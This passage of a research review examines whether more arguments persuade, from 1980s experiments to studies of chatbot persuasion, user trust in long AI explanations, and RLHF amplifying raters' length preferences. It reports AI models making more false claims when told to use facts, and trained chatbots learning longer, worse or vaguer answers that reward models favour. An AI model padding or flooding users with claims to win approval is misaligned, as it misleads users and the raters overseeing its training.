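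The 1983 study is a useful comparison for the number of arguments because it came from the same research programme as the 1984 experiments, used the same exam proposal and had groups of a similar size. When other researchers repeated it with many more people, the results under one procedure kept their direction but shrank to a fraction of their original size. The 1984 effect of number could shrink in the same way, and if it started from a more typical size than 2.4 standard deviations, little might be left. But this inference rests on the similarity between the studies. Nobody has tested the effect of number on this scale, and an effect on uninvolved readers does not depend on whether people who enjoy thinking are better judges of arguments.

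### What a new test would have to settle

Wegener and Fabrigar (2018), in *Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence*, argue that replications rarely advance a theory when their results have several possible explanations. They are particularly concerned about whether measures and manipulations work the same way in a new sample, which repeating a procedure exactly doesn't guarantee. They say researchers replicating a study should test rival explanations as thoroughly as researchers reporting a new effect, but seldom do.

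Their standard is demanding, because someone can always think of another difference between two samples. But it is reasonable for the 1984 experiments, since both argument quality and involvement depend on the audience. An argument that careful students found strong in the early 1980s might seem ordinary to students in 2026. Researchers can check this by repeating the pretest with present-day readers. They can also check within the experiment whether argument quality affects involved readers. If those readers do not prefer the strong arguments, the experiment has not recreated the original conditions, regardless of its result for the number of arguments.

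Planning both exact and approximate replications should make a null result easier to interpret. If an exact replication fails, the effect may never have been real, or the old materials may no longer work. If replications with new materials also fail, the second explanation becomes less likely.

The four replications could be useful together without each being enormous. If nine arguments have an advantage of a quarter of a standard deviation among uninvolved readers, and the advantage is the same in all four studies, about 250 people in each would give the combined analysis 80% power to detect it. Showing that involved readers respond differently by the same amount would take about 500 people in each. Hornikx and Hoeken intend to pool replications, and leaving out the original experiment would keep its possibly exaggerated estimate from raising the average.

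A preregistration could also specify which result would count as a success. For the more-is-better rule, the registered prediction would be that nine weak arguments persuade uninvolved readers more than three weak ones, because an average benefit across weak and strong messages could come from the strong ones alone. If the true effect is a quarter of a standard deviation, that comparison alone needs about 250 people in each group.

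If the number of arguments again makes no difference, the researchers will need to know how carefully the uninvolved readers read. Reading times and recall scores could show whether they skimmed, as the theory requires, or read as carefully as the 1987 students may have. A question about the writer's motives would also be useful, because readers who notice a long list may think someone is trying hard to persuade them.

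## Many arguments can signal expertise and an intent to persuade

Readers can also draw conclusions about a writer from the number of arguments they give. Abby Bergman, Mohamed Hussein, Rhia Catapano and Zakary Tormala studied two such conclusions in *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025). A writer who gives many arguments seems to know the subject well, which should make the message more persuasive, but also seems determined to win readers over, which should make it less persuasive.

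The work consisted of five experiments with more than 3,000 people, according to *How Every Extra Argument Raises Your Expertise and Their Guard*, Rinaldo's blog post for people who give presentations at work. In one experiment, the message was an email supporting a ballot measure, supposedly written by a member of the community. Half of the 475 participants saw one argument for the measure and the other half saw nine. Readers of nine arguments thought the sender was more of an expert and also keener to persuade them. The two impressions largely cancelled out, and nine arguments were about as persuasive as one. Messages about a new coffee brand and healthcare policy produced the same pattern.

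This null result is more informative than the one from 1987. About 237 people read each email, so the 95% confidence interval extends only about 0.18 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. If the estimate was close to zero, a benefit as large as the one among Chaiken's uninvolved students, a quarter of a standard deviation, is unlikely here.

### How two effects can hide each other

An indirect effect is the part of an effect that works through something in between, in this case readers' impression of the writer. Researchers estimate it by multiplying two numbers: how much the longer list changes that impression, and how much attitudes differ for each extra point on the impression rating.

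Suppose that giving nine arguments instead of one raises perceived expertise by 0.6 points, and that each of those points makes attitudes 0.5 points more favourable. Suppose it also raises perceived intent to persuade by 0.7 points, each of which makes attitudes 0.4 points less favourable. If the number of arguments has no other effect, these invented figures give:

effect through expertise = 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.30

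effect through intent = 0.7 × (−0.4) = −0.28

total effect = +0.02

Statisticians call this suppression. A researcher who measured only attitudes would conclude that readers had ignored the number of arguments, when they had responded to it in two opposite ways. This could explain some of the earlier null results, since neither Chaiken nor the 1987 researchers set out to measure whether a longer list made the writer seem pushy.

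### Coffee posts and restaurant reviews

Catapano described three experiments of this kind in 2023. In the first, 369 people imagined that someone they followed on Instagram had recommended an unnamed brand of cold-brew coffee, giving either three or nine reasons. The researchers drew the reasons at random from a list of ten, so the extra reasons were no weaker on average. Nine reasons made the recommender seem more knowledgeable and more biased than three did. They also made attitudes to the coffee slightly more favourable, but did not make people more interested in trying it.

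In the second experiment, 374 people read either one or ten positive reviews of a restaurant called HappyGreens, all by the same reviewer. Ten reviews again increased perceived expertise and bias. They made no difference to people's attitudes, their interest in trying the restaurant or their wish to hear from the reviewer again. In the third experiment, 969 people each read between one and ten reviews. Ten reviews were no more persuasive than one, but with only about 97 people in each group, that comparison would reliably detect only effects of 0.4 standard deviations or more.

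These three experiments and the five from 2025 probably come from one project, so it would be a mistake to count them as independent. Catapano had worked with Hussein and Tormala, who also co-authored the later article, and Hussein's CV (2025) lists a 2021 conference talk by the same three people with nearly the same title. Both sets include an experiment on a new or unnamed brand of coffee, which may be the same experiment.

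The accounts describe the unfavourable impression differently. Catapano's team measured bias by asking whether the coffee drinker had a biased perspective, seemed one-sided, or had "a vested interest or a hidden agenda". The 2025 article refers to persuasive intent instead. Someone who campaigns openly for a ballot measure wants to persuade people but may not be hiding anything. A reader could also find nine compliments and no criticisms one-sided but think the writer was just enthusiastic.

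The restaurant experiments are also an odd test of the number of arguments. Ten reviews by one customer contain more reasons than a single review, but most people would find it strange for anyone to review the same restaurant ten times, and they might suspect a fake account. They would have less reason for suspicion if the customer had written one review with ten reasons. The coffee and ballot experiments are closer to the 1984 design, although their longer versions also contained more words.

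### What the ratings cannot establish

The researchers randomly assigned people to long or short messages, so we can be fairly confident that the longer messages caused the higher ratings of expertise and bias. Random assignment doesn't establish whether those impressions then changed anyone's attitude. The evidence for that step is a correlation among the participants, which has the same weakness as the correlation between thoughts and attitudes in the Dutch exam experiment.

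People who already like cold-brew coffee may think someone who praises it is more knowledgeable and less biased, even if those impressions did not affect their attitude toward the coffee. This is more plausible in the coffee experiment because people rated the product before they rated the person recommending it.

Such a correlation could produce apparent suppression. In the standard analysis, the indirect effects and any remaining direct effect must add up to the total effect. Suppose nine reasons raise both ratings and leave attitudes unchanged, and liking for coffee is the only reason the ratings are related to attitudes. The analysis will still show a positive indirect effect through expertise and a negative one through bias. Researchers can adjust for liking if they measure it beforehand, but there may be other influences they did not think to measure.

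How readers combine arguments could also explain the lack of benefit, regardless of what they think of the writer. Obermaier and Koch found that adding clearly weak arguments made a strong argument less persuasive, in messages about railway construction, renovation and a full-body health check. They inferred that readers average arguments instead of adding them up. Weak arguments are unlikely to have diluted strong ones in the coffee experiment, because both versions drew on the same list. But if readers average, nine reasons will persuade them no more than three of the same quality, whether or not they suspect an intent to persuade.

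In another experiment, Bergman and colleagues tested whether these impressions matter by changing how much weight readers gave them. According to Rinaldo, they told some participants to listen to experts and others to be wary of people with an agenda. Nine arguments were more persuasive than the short version after the advice about experts, and less persuasive after the warning about agendas.

The invented figures from earlier show how this could happen. If the warning halves the weight of expertise, the total effect becomes 0.15 − 0.28, or −0.13. If the other advice halves the weight of persuasive intent, the total becomes 0.30 − 0.14, or +0.16. Neither averaging nor a prior liking for the product easily explains why the advantage reverses, so this experiment is better evidence for the theory than the mediation analyses.

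The participants had just received advice on what kind of person to trust, so some may have looked for signs of expertise or of an agenda, or guessed what the researchers expected. The result shows that people can use the length of a list to judge a writer when they have a reason to, but it is weaker evidence that they do so unprompted while glancing at a post.

### How many arguments are too many?

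Catapano's team expected a writer to seem biased after giving more arguments than is normal for the setting. In their third experiment, they asked participants how many reviews of one restaurant a person usually leaves, and how many would seem too many. Most (84%) expected one review, and the average answer for "too many" was 3.32.

The researchers then compared one review with two. The second review made the writer seem both more expert and more biased, but attitudes did not change. This fits the idea that suspicion begins just past the norm, although the number of reviews that participants called too many was, on average, higher than two. An average can hide variation. If some people start to object at two reviews and others at five, perceived bias will increase gradually, without a clear threshold.

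The experiment measured what people considered normal but did not change it. A direct test would show some participants a website where customers usually give one reason and others a website where they usually give ten. Everyone would then read the same nine-reason review. If the norm matters, the reviewer should seem more biased on the first website.

Norms might also help to explain why the 1984 students responded well to nine arguments. An editorial about university policy is supposed to make a case, so several reasons would not seem strange in one, while nine reasons to try an iced coffee look more like a sales pitch. Many people do seem to expect long cases to work, since 59% of the 249 people Catapano asked thought that many arguments would be more persuasive than a few. But the 1984 experiments and the recent ones also differ in their topics, participants and presentation of the arguments,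 and no one has shown that norms explain the different results.

### When the writer has nothing to sell

It can be sensible to distrust a long list of arguments from a stranger. In an invented example, customers write 50 product recommendations and paid promoters write another 50. Of the products that customers recommend, 40 are good, compared with 10 of the promoters' products. Customers give nine arguments for 60% of their good products and 20% of their bad ones. Promoters try harder and give nine for 90% of their good products and 80% of their bad ones. Both groups give three arguments for the rest. The table shows what share of the recommended products are good under these assumptions.

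| Who wrote the recommendation | Three arguments | Nine arguments |
|---|---|---|
| A customer | 67% | 92% |
| A promoter | 11% | 22% |
| The reader cannot tell | 52% | 49% |

If readers know which kind of writer wrote a recommendation, nine arguments are better evidence for the product than three. But promoters wrote 61% of the recommendations with nine arguments and only 27% of those with three. For readers who cannot tell the two kinds of writer apart, the longer list is evidence for the product and also evidence that a promoter wrote it, and in this example these effects roughly cancel out. A rational reader could therefore respond as the participants did.

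More arguments should help most when the writer clearly has nothing to gain. Wharton@Work's *For Effective Persuasion, Turn the Focus off of Yourself* (2014) describes experiments by Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson in which claims beyond the third made people sceptical. Rinaldo adds that further claims kept helping when the source had no stake. People may see an AI system as such a source, but *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that people argue back less with an AI than with a person because they think the AI is harder to persuade, not because they think it is impartial.

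The example also implies that more arguments should make a text somewhat more persuasive when readers already know the writer is selling something, because readers then learn little about the writer's motive from a longer list. Advertisements are an obvious place to look for this effect.

### Extra claims for chairs and handbags

Pozharliev and colleagues studied companies' own social media posts, where the intent to sell is obvious. They expected extra claims to help practical products but not products that people buy mainly for pleasure. They reasoned that online shoppers feel uneasy about buying a practical product they cannot inspect, and that more information reassures them. They expected shoppers to judge a luxury bag by its looks and their own feelings instead.

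In three of their experiments, with 228, 308 and 244 participants, people saw a fictitious brand's Instagram post containing either one claim or three, and rated how likely they were to buy the product. In the last experiment, some versions of the post also offered help and advice from the company.

| Product | One claim | Three claims |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 2.53 | 3.75 |
| Sunglasses | 3.04 | 3.08 |
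| Office chair | 2.71 | 3.55 |
| Handbag | 2.73 | 2.70 |
| Office chair, no help offered | 2.28 | 2.99 |
| Office chair, help offered | 3.03 | 3.06 |

Three claims were reliably better than one for the eyeglasses, and for the office chair when the company offered no help. They made practically no difference for the sunglasses or the handbag. In a further experiment, the researchers described the same chair as either functional or enjoyable. More claims made people less uneasy about buying the functional chair online (2.82 with the short post and 1.90 with the long one, p = .002). Unease about the enjoyable chair rose slightly, but not reliably. So the difference between functional and enjoyable products does not depend on comparing two different objects.

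In the office chair and handbag experiment, three claims lowered unease about the chair by 0.47 points, and each one-point drop in unease went with 0.33 points more willingness to buy. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect through unease of about 0.15 points, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.30. Willingness to buy rose by 0.84 points in total, so reduced unease accounts for less than a fifth of the increase, even if we accept that it made people more willing to buy.

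Pozharliev and colleagues went beyond that correlation in their last experiment by offering customers help. The offer should remove the unease, so extra claims would no longer be needed to reduce it, and the benefit of those claims did disappear. This is stronger evidence than measuring unease, but an offer of help is also a reason to buy. If it is counted as one, the four posts contained one, two, three and four reasons, and their average ratings were 2.28, 3.03, 2.99 and 3.06, respectively. Nearly all the improvement came with the second reason, so the extra claims may have stopped helping because two reasons were enough.

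The claims were minor. The longer eyeglasses post added that the design and materials were new and that the glasses came in four colours. It had 22 words, compared with nine in the shorter post. A shopper might find the colours useful to know, so the posts differed in information and length as well as in the number of claims.

The researchers tried to separate length from the number of arguments in an analysis of 7,178 tweets by eight large brands, including Samsung, Dior and Walmart. Software sorted the words into three topics and counted how many each tweet covered. These counts agreed fairly well with people's judgements of how many arguments 100 of the tweets contained (r = .69). Tweets about practical products got about 11% more likes and retweets for each standard deviation increase in the count. Tweets about pleasurable products showed no such increase.

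This analysis controlled for word count, and among tweets with the same number of topics, longer ones got fewer likes and retweets. This is some of the better evidence that covering more points and using more words can have different effects. But topics aren't quite the same as arguments, and people can like a tweet without agreeing with it. Brands may also cover more topics when they have bigger news. The analysis accounted for some brands being more popular than others, but not for their followers responding differently to extra topics, so the difference between practical and pleasurable products could partly reflect differences between Samsung's followers and Dior's.

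These results fit the idea that extra claims do little harm when the motive to persuade is already obvious. But Pozharliev and colleagues did not test this idea, since they used no more than three claims and never compared a company with an independent reviewer.

### What this means for uninvolved readers

None of these experiments varied involvement. The participants probably had little at stake, since the coffee had no brand name and the community member who wrote about the ballot measure was fictional. On the usual reading of the 1984 experiments, they should have agreed noticeably more after reading a longer list, but mostly they did not. This is evidence against the idea that more arguments persuade uninvolved readers in every setting.

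Evidence from an online study counts less against a narrower rule about readers who are barely paying attention. Participants have a short message in front of them and know that questions are coming, so they may read it carefully even if they do not care about it. Suspecting a writer may also take more thought than being impressed by one. A reader who notices nine reasons can conclude at once that the writer knows a lot, but may need to think further before wondering why anyone would go to such trouble. If so, hurried readers would show the benefit of a long list without much of the penalty, which is what Petty and Cacioppo reported.

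On the other hand, suspicion may also be a shortcut. According to Rinaldo's summary of Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model, people who detect an attempt to persuade them switch from judging the content to judging the person. People who have seen a lot of advertising can probably do this quickly. Researchers could test whether suspicion takes effort by giving some readers a distracting task. If it does, distraction should make a long list more persuasive. If suspicion is automatic, the impressions of expertise and intent to persuade should stay in balance.

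Pozharliev and colleagues assumed that people think less carefully about pleasurable products and rely more on peripheral cues. If they are right, and the number of claims is such a cue, extra claims should have helped the handbag at least as much as the office chair, but the office chair benefited more. However, the researchers did not measure how carefully people read, and they distinguished product type from involvement, so the result is only weak evidence against the 1984 account.

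The recent experiments also did not compare strong arguments with weak ones. Catapano's conclusions are about convincing reasons, and nine weak reasons might make a writer seem keen to persuade but not expert. If so, a long list of weak arguments should persuade less than a short one, even among people who never examine the arguments closely. In the 1984 study, however, students with little at stake were more persuaded by the longer list of weak arguments.

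It is also unclear whether readers who count arguments apply the more-is-better rule directly or first decide that the writer must be an expert. The low-knowledge students in Wood's experiment responded to length apparently without seeing the speaker as more expert, which suggests that an impression of expertise is not always necessary. Researchers could test this by attributing nine arguments either to one person or to nine people who give one each. None of the nine people would seem especially expert or pushy, so if their arguments still persuaded readers more than three arguments from three people, the impression of a single well-informed author could not explain the difference.

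## How added claims and longer explanations in AI answers affect users

A chatbot can produce dozens of arguments on almost any subject in seconds, so researchers can study the number of arguments across thousands of conversations. In December 2025 *Science* published one of the largest such studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

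### Counting claims in political conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which 42,357 adults in the UK took part a total of 76,977 times. Most of them discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 positions on subjects such as immigration and mortgage rates. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants gave their opinion on three scales from 0 to 100 before and after. The measure of persuasion was the difference in final opinion, in percentage points, between people who had these conversations and a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

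Their main measure of content was information density, the number of checkable factual claims the AI made in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to pick out the claims, 466,769 in all, and its counts for 198 messages correlated with those of two professional fact-checkers (r = .87). Despite its name, the measure is a total, not a rate, so padding doesn't lower it. It also differs from the number of arguments, because one argument can contain several checkable claims or none. An appeal to fairness adds nothing to the total, while the single argument about Duke University from the exam experiments contains at least two claims, one about grades there and one about grades at similar schools.

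The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. Some models were told to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or draw out their views before arguing, and some were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to present plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction only to be persuasive. Strategies that produced more claims were generally more persuasive (r = .77), by about 0.3 points per additional claim. Across every combination of model, training and strategy, information density explained an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

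Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the strategies, not the number of claims, so we can't conclude that each extra claim added 0.3 points. A strategy changes much else about a conversation. For example, a model that asks about someone's views first will make fewer claims, but it will also start arguing later. The correlation is also imprecise (95% interval .09 to .99) because it is based on only eight strategies in four sets of conversations.

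Another of their results suggests that something besides the added claims increased persuasion. They trained a separate model to predict which of 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and showed participants only that reply. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain.

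More claims also meant more false ones. A second model with web access rated 81% of claims as accurate overall, but the share fell when models were instructed to use facts. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it fell from 78% to 62%, while the number of claims per conversation rose from fewer than 10 to more than 25. Participants therefore read very roughly 16 true and 10 false claims per conversation, up from eight true and two false.

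LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that the AI's most persuasive arguments tend to be the least accurate. This summary is loose because the study compared models and instructions, not individual arguments. The false claims look more like a by-product than a cause of persuasion. Across conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Training that made models more accurate left their persuasiveness about the same. Telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

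Newer models probably make more claims without being prompted to make more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the persuasion prompt and 60 of the positions from the earlier experiments and counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in those experiments.

### Cutting the AI's messages short

Two studies from 2026 come closer to varying the number of claims directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters, on ten UK policy issues. In one experiment, they randomly assigned some participants to an AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. Its messages averaged 55 words and took about a minute and a half to arrive, compared with 294 words and less than a second for the unrestricted AI.

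In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied conversations in which an AI argued against a conspiracy theory the participant believed. They told some of the AIs to keep their replies "as short as possible while still being persuasive". In the table, the effect for policy issues is the change in opinion relative to a neutral conversation, and the effect for conspiracy theories is the fall in belief on a scale from 0 to 100. The words per conversation on policy issues are estimates based on the average message length and number of exchanges.

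| Study and version | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Words per claim | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, full length | about 1,900 | 37 | 52 | about 14 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, short and slow | about 350 | 12 | 29 | about 10 |
| Costello and colleagues, full length | 1,226 | 26.2 | 47 | 10.9 |
| Costello and colleagues, short | 588 | 17.7 | 33 | 13.8 |

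On policy issues, the short messages were 4.2 points less persuasive (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5). They contained nearly twice as many claims per word, but this did not make up for having fewer claims overall. Participants also had to wait for each reply and enjoyed the conversation less, so the missing claims or words may not explain the entire loss.

When Hackenburg and colleagues entered claims and words in the same statistical model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. But in the same experiment, debaters who had received some coaching were exactly as persuasive as the short and slow AI while apparently making far fewer claims. Their messages were about as long (59 words, compared with the AI's 55). The reported increase from coaching (1.6 claims, or 54%) implies that they made fewer than five claims per conversation, compared with the AI's 12. The debaters may have chosen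 better claims or argued more skilfully.

Costello and colleagues found no loss from shorter replies. The short version did an estimated 2.7 points better after adjusting for initial belief (95% interval from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better). If each claim added 0.3 points, as the 2025 slope suggests, removing 8.5 claims should have caused a loss of about 2.6 points, which is outside that interval. The same slope predicts a loss of 7.5 points for the short and slow AI, but the actual loss was 4.2 points.

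Both results are easier to reconcile if additional claims matter less as they accumulate. In their 2026 analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues related persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims, so that each doubling adds the same amount:

gain per doubling = 4.2 / log₂(37/12) ≈ 2.6 points

expected loss from 26.2 to 17.7 claims = 2.6 × log₂(26.2/17.7) ≈ 1.5 points

A loss of 1.5 points is just about compatible with what Costello and colleagues found. The comparison is rough, because people may not give up a conspiracy theory the same way they change their minds about a policy. An AI that has to be brief but persuasive may also drop its least useful claims first. If so, losing a third of its claims would make it only slightly less persuasive.

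Diminishing returns would also help explain why a single message can be so persuasive. In a second experiment, Costello and colleagues found that one tailored reply had an estimated 79% of the effect of a whole conversation, though the interval runs from 58% to 101%.

### Weighing the claims or counting them

If more claims persuade people, they may be considering each claim, or they may be impressed by how many there are. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues leaned towards the first explanation and cited the elaboration likelihood model for the idea that substantive information persuades. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues mentioned both, citing the 1984 experiments for the second. They added a third explanation, that an AI that makes more claims is more likely to include one that a particular person finds convincing. They say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

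Costello and colleagues also told some AIs to persuade without evidence or reasoning, though these AIs still said the theory was false. Belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. Evidence and reasoning clearly mattered, but removing them left people with no arguments to count or evaluate, so people in the standard version may have responded to the number of arguments, their quality, or both.

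Participants in the 2026 policy experiments judged accuracy poorly. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and the share of claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (r = .05). This does not necessarily mean that participants were counting claims, because someone can think hard about a statistic and still accept a false one if they have no means of checking it. Even the Dutch students who might have to sit an exam overlooked the flawed evidence for it.

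The duration of the effects may be better evidence, because Petty and Cacioppo expected opinions based on cues to fade sooner. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect on people who returned after five to ten months had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of the original. Some of the change was therefore real and lasting, but identifying its source would require a comparison with opinions known to rest on a cue.

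Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to think of objections. If so, the AI's effects should have faded faster than those of slower human messages. The estimates don't show faster fading, since the human persuaders kept only about 5% of their effect, but they are too uncertain to rule it out. The interval for the human persuaders' remaining effect runs from −1.1 to 1.9 points, so they could have kept anything from none of their effect to about a quarter of it. The AI could have kept between 3% and 26%.

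Costello and colleagues asked participants how important the conspiracy theory was to their understanding of the world, which is a kind of involvement. The conversation lowered belief by 9.8 points among people who called the theory very important and by 14.7 among the rest, but the effect did not vary reliably with importance (p = .11). A cue should have a weaker effect on involved people, but a weaker effect could also occur because people defend beliefs that are central to their worldview. Johnson and Eagly treated that kind of involvement separately from having a practical stake.

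Data from an earlier experiment on conspiracy theories weakly suggest the opposite. People who scored one standard deviation higher on open-minded thinking responded 3.7 points more to the AI (95% interval 0.5 to 6.9). That would make sense if they were considering the evidence. But the researchers measured open-mindedness about 12 days after the conversation, and the Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit an effect than no effect, was 1.09, too close to 1 to favour either.

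In the 2026 policy experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more). Similarly, longer arguments swayed the students in Wood's experiment who knew little about the topic. But people who know less about a policy have more to learn from each fact, which could also explain the difference.

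None of these experiments added claims that careful readers would find weak, as Petty and Cacioppo did to test whether people count arguments rather than weigh them. The AIs were trying to persuade and presumably chose claims that seemed to help their case, so more claims should persuade more whether readers count them or weigh them. Researchers could have an AI add true but trivial claims to a good answer, after checking that careful readers find them unconvincing. They would also need to vary how much the issue matters to each participant.

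### Longer explanations and unearned confidence

Most political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so experiments on them show little about whether longer answers make people better judges. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used questions with known answers. Its 301 participants, all in the United States, each saw 40 questions with an AI's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Most saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, and the others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o.

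In one set of experiments, with 179 of these people, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure the AI sounded, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". The shortest version gave only the answer and how sure the AI was, in about nine words. Short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones 64 to 115. Each question appeared about equally often in every version, so a longer explanation did not indicate that the answer was right.

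Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones (Bayes factor 25), and more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none (Bayes factor over 100). But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

These are separate outcomes, because people can become more confident in every answer without getting any better at ranking them. UC Irvine (2025) quotes Steyvers calling the mismatch between the AI's knowledge and people's impression of it the calibration gap. People are well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers they rate at 70% turn out to be right. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher ratings than wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured the two like this:

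calibration error = Σ (share of answers in each confidence band) × |average confidence − share correct|

discrimination = probability that a random right answer gets a higher rating than a random wrong one

A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. After reading short explanations, a user gives 50 of the answers a 70% chance of being right, and 35 of them are. The user gives the other 50 a 50% chance, and 25 of them are right. The ratings match the accuracy of each group, so the user's calibration error is zero. If long explanations add 15 points to every rating, the ratings become 85% and 65%, and the calibration error rises to 0.15. Discrimination, the chance that a right answer is rated above a wrong one, stays at about 0.60 (counting ties as half) because the order of the answers hasn't changed.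 A user who accepts any answer rated above 60% would now accept all 100 answers instead of 50, and the additional 50 include 25 right answers and 25 wrong ones.

Discrimination scores were 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation, neither much better than guessing. The data are about four times as likely if there is no difference as if there is one (Bayes factor 0.23). The models' internal probabilities scored much higher, at about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

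Steyvers and colleagues concluded that people processed the explanations shallowly and relied on simple cues such as length, citing the 1984 experiments in support. Their results fit that account, but the longer explanations also contained more reasoning. The explanations of about 30 words add a first reason to the nine-word versions, as in the photocopier experiment, and the 100-word explanations add further steps and details.

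In their example, two carts collide and stick together. The short explanation confidently gave a wrong reason, that collisions conserve velocity. The long one gave the real reason, that carts stuck together must move at the same speed and in the same direction, and ruled out some of the other options. Someone who found the long version more convincing could have been reading it carefully.

Participants may also have lacked the knowledge to judge the reasoning, however hard they tried. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not reliably better at spotting the AI's mistakes. A cleaner test of length would add words without adding reasons. Steyvers and colleagues cite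 a randomised trial by Goldberg and colleagues that did this, in which people judged longer peer reviews of research papers more favourably although the information was the same.

Participants were, however, less confident when the AI said it was unsure. To simulate a better system, the researchers kept only the ratings of answers whose wording matched the AI's internal probability, and in this subset both calibration and discrimination improved. Brief statements of uncertainty therefore helped more than long explanations. Participants' own answers did not become more accurate, though, because recognising that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell them which answer is right.

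Users had trouble judging accuracy in both the studies of claims and the studies of explanations. In the 2026 policy experiments, false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with users' feeling that they had learned a lot. The findings on length are less consistent, because Costello and colleagues halved the AI's replies without making them less effective. One possible reason is that their participants were discussing a theory they believed in and had explained in their own words, whereas Steyvers's participants were judging answers to unfamiliar questions that had no bearing on their lives. Under the elaboration likelihood model, length should matter more in the second case. But the studies also measured different outcomes, which were giving up a belief in Costello's and trusting an answer in Steyvers's.

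Researchers could compare the effects of added claims and added length by having an AI defend both right and wrong answers, sometimes adding relevant facts and sometimes restating the same point at equal length. If the facts help people judge, they should raise confidence more for right answers than for wrong ones. If people respond only to length, facts and restatements should raise confidence equally, whether or not the answer is right.

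## Whether hurried raters reward AI answers with more points

Raters face much the same problem as users when they judge AI answers, but developers also use raters' choices to train chatbots. If raters reward lists for their length, chatbots may learn to write long lists.

### How a choice becomes training

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes how contractors rate ChatGPT answers for OpenAI. They read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and rate and critique several answers. Unpaid visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. Both activities produce preference data, a record of which answers people preferred.

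Developers use these data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually in two steps. They first train a reward model to predict people's judgements, because asking people about every answer during training would cost too much (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

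Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that a choice between two answers shows which one the rater preferred but not how strongly. It also doesn't show why. One rater may choose a nine-point answer because the seventh point solved the problem, and another because nine points looked thorough, but their choices look identical in the data.

A slight preference for length can grow in training. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. A reward model that matches their choices will score the longer answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. A standard formula for this kind of training then gives the chatbot's odds of writing a long answer:

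new odds = old odds × exp(0.20/β)

Here β is how strongly the developer holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. If the chatbot originally wrote long and short answers equally often and β is 1, after training it will write long ones 55% of the time, as often as raters chose them. If β is 0.1, it will write them 88% of the time, and if β is 0.05, 98%. Training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores highest, so a small advantage in score for long answers can make most of its answers long.

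*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data. Earlier, in 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained a model using a reward model based on Stack Exchange upvotes. According to Wen and colleagues, the trained model's answers became longer and worse.

Reward models can also learn preferences that people do not share. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as wordiness or list formatting, then compared reward models' preferences with the majority view of three people. Across five features, exaggeration correlated slightly negatively with people's preferences (average r = −0.12) but positively with those of a strong reward model (r = 0.36).

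One of the five features, vagueness, is close to the number of arguments, because the vague versions contained many general claims instead of a few specific ones. In one example, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague answer says that exercise helps with weight, body composition, health and well-being. Reward models' choices differed from people's on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness, and the models gave the vague version the higher score far more often than people preferred it.

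Reward models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, and people liked lists about as much. Lists make points easier to read as well as easier to count, so this preference does not show that people were counting.

### What raters have to work with

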